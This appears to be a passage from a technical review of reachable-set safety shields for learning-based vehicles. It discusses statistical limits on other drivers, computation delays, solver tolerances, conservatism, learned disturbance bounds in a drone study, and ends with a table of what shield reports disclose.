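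This guarantee requires a linear model, known noise limits and a known starting set. Every group must also contain enough information to determine the full state over time. The number of sets can grow quickly with each step, so Niazi and colleagues suggest ways to limit the computation. Their examples include a model of a three-storey building, but a car needs faster updates and has nonlinear equations. The method also does not address cases where every sensor misses a pedestrian.

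No published study seems to have tested how a driving shield that computes reachable sets handles sensor attacks or perception errors, but the literature search was brief and could have missed one.

### Drivers outside the limits

The limits assumed for other drivers need statistical support too. If none of 3,000 recorded drivers brakes harder than the assumed limit, up to 1 driver in 1,000 may still do so, by the same calculation as for collisions. A car in heavy traffic can meet 1,000 drivers in a day.

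Paparusso and colleagues deliberately broke one of their assumptions by training their traffic predictor with different forces between the agents from those in the test. The crash rate rose from 3.3 to 13.3 per cent with ZAPP and from 30 to 46.7 per cent with MATS. If each percentage comes from 30 runs, ZAPP went from one crash to four, and a difference that large would occur by chance about a third of the time. This is the right kind of test, but it needs more runs.

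### When the computation is late

A car keeps moving while its shield computes. At 20 m/s, a 0.1 s computation that starts from the measured position produces a plan that begins 2 m behind the car. To avoid this, Kochdumper and colleagues suggest starting from the set of states the car could be in when a reserved computing time is up. The shield can compute this set because it has already approved the action the car will carry out until then. If the computation overruns, the car stays on the previous safe plan or starts a fail-safe manoeuvre.

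Starting from the predicted set adds little conservatism. With a speed error of 0.5 m/s and a disturbance of 0.2 m/s², predicting 0.1 s ahead adds only 5 cm of position uncertainty in each direction.

The time reserved for planning has to cover the slowest cases, which average times do not show. In the traffic test, the shield made a new plan every 0.4 s, so if one plan in a thousand took too long, there would be about nine delays an hour. Each delay would make the ride less comfortable if the car had a stored stop to fall back on, but without one the car could reach the end of its verified plan before a new one was ready.

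*An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (Musau, Hamilton and colleagues, 2022) instead uses a reachability algorithm with a guaranteed computing time. An algorithm can meet a deadline by computing a coarse set first and refining it while time remains. The coarse set is already safe to use, so stopping early only makes the shield more cautious.

### Mistakes in the code

The wrong cosine in the RTS paper also appears in the car model of Raeesi and colleagues. A simulator with the same equations would not reveal the error, but a simple case does. If the car points straight along the road at 20 m/s and slides sideways at 0.3 m/s, its speed along the road is 20 m/s, but the printed formula gives 19.7. Engineers should check the code against cases they can solve by hand and against a simulator that someone else wrote.

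Testers can simulate thousands of drives with random and extreme disturbances within the assumed bounds. If any drive leaves the computed reachable set by more than the simulator's error, the software or the model is wrong.

Optimisation solvers are less exact than ordinary computer arithmetic, whose rounding errors are far too small to matter on a road. Gurobi, one of the solvers that Kochdumper and colleagues use, by default accepts a variable as a whole number if it is within 0.00001 of a whole number. If a condition multiplies that variable by 1,000, the error can reach 0.01, which is a centimetre if the condition is in metres. A projected action lies on the edge of the verified region, so a small error can put it outside. The shield should therefore insert the final action into the reachable set and check it again with a small margin.

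### Needless stops

A car can easily avoid all collisions if it does not have to reach a goal. Musau and colleagues note that a designer could use the safety controller all the time. A collision count is therefore useful only alongside the share of goals reached and the number of stops.

The intervention rate depends on the agent as well as on how conservative the shield is. It was 3.3 per cent for the RTS car and 88 per cent in the drone comparison by Kochdumper and colleagues. A better measure of conservatism is the share of rejected actions that were safe. Engineers can estimate this by simulating each rejected action many times with different disturbances and traffic. If none of the runs ends in a collision, the rejection was probably needless, though sampling cannot prove it.

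Kochdumper and colleagues name one more source of conservatism in their shield, besides the over-approximation, the shared error bound and the fixed type of plan described earlier. The shield enlarges obstacles by moving their sides outwards, which adds too much at the corners. If the uncertainty is 0.5 m in every direction, the corner of a rectangle moves by 0.71 m.

They point out that designers can make all four effects as small as they like, for example with shorter time steps or more segments. This takes more computing time, and it does not help if the assumed disturbances are too large.

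The 2026 drone study by Hadjiloizou and colleagues addresses that problem. Reflected air pushes the drone around near the canyon walls, while the air elsewhere is calmer. A fixed worst-case bound treats the whole flight like its roughest part. Their program instead calculates the disturbance at each step as the difference between the measured state and the state the model predicted. A regression model learns from these values during the flight and predicts the mean and standard deviation of the disturbance for the next few steps. The shield uses the mean plus or minus three standard deviations as its bounds.

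An action passes if the resulting reachable set avoids the walls and the drone could still return to its current state. Otherwise, a conventional controller takes over. The average share of actions judged safe in the canyon rose from 24.99 per cent with fixed bounds to 63.1 per cent with learned bounds, over five flights with each.

Accepting a higher share of actions is an improvement only if the bounds are still correct, since a shield that accepted everything would score 100 per cent. If the disturbance is normally distributed, bounds of three standard deviations exclude 0.27 per cent of values in each direction of motion. At the drone's 50 steps a second, a value would fall outside the bounds in a given direction about once every 7 seconds. Most of these values would be harmless, but the bounds are no longer a hard guarantee. Hadjiloizou and colleagues state that the method does not cover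 sudden events, such as someone pushing the drone, and a car hitting a patch of ice would be a similar case.

The paper does not report how often the real disturbance left the predicted bounds, which is the figure a reviewer would need most. The drone also received its exact position from a motion-capture system, so the flights did not test perception. The safest approach would be to widen the learned bounds immediately but narrow them only after many measurements.

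### Tests on full-size cars

*Online monitoring for safe pedestrian-vehicle interactions* (2019) mentions earlier work that demonstrated online verification of lane changes on a Cadillac SRX, using linearised equations for the car and accounting for all possible behaviours of the surrounding cars. This probably refers to the test drives by Althoff and Dolan at Carnegie Mellon University. The demonstration shows that online verification can run on a full-size car, but the driving program was not a reinforcement learning agent.

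A brief search found no published test of a learning agent with a zonotope shield on a full-size car. The closest tests use model cars. Musau and colleagues tested their safety check on a one-tenth-scale racing car with several kinds of controller, including learned ones. They varied the speed, the number of opponents and the uncertainty, which is a good plan for a larger test. However, they assume that opponents keep the same speed and direction for a short time, which a braking driver does not do.

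Raeesi and colleagues argue that their shield can overcome the gap between simulation and reality because it computes quickly enough. Speed would fix only late computation, leaving the other six failures in the table.

### What a report should disclose

The first column below lists what any report on a shield should include. The other two columns show how much of this the papers on the two driving tests provide.

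| Disclosure | Kochdumper and colleagues, traffic test | Raeesi and colleagues, motorway test |
|---|---|---|
| Bounds on the car, and their source | Taken from an earlier paper | Tracking error from random samples |
| Bounds on other road users, and their source | Physical limits and traffic rules in SPOT | None stated |
| Period the guarantee covers | 0.8 s | Until the car has stopped |
| Number and variety of test episodes | 2,000 scenarios from a public collection | 500 episodes with traffic at constant speed |
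| Intervention rate | Not given | Not given |
| Fallback rate | Not given | Only the share of episodes that ended in a stop, 0% |
| Worst-case computing time | Only the average solver time, 0.043 s | Only the average planning time, 0.056 s |
| Results with assumptions deliberately broken | None | None |
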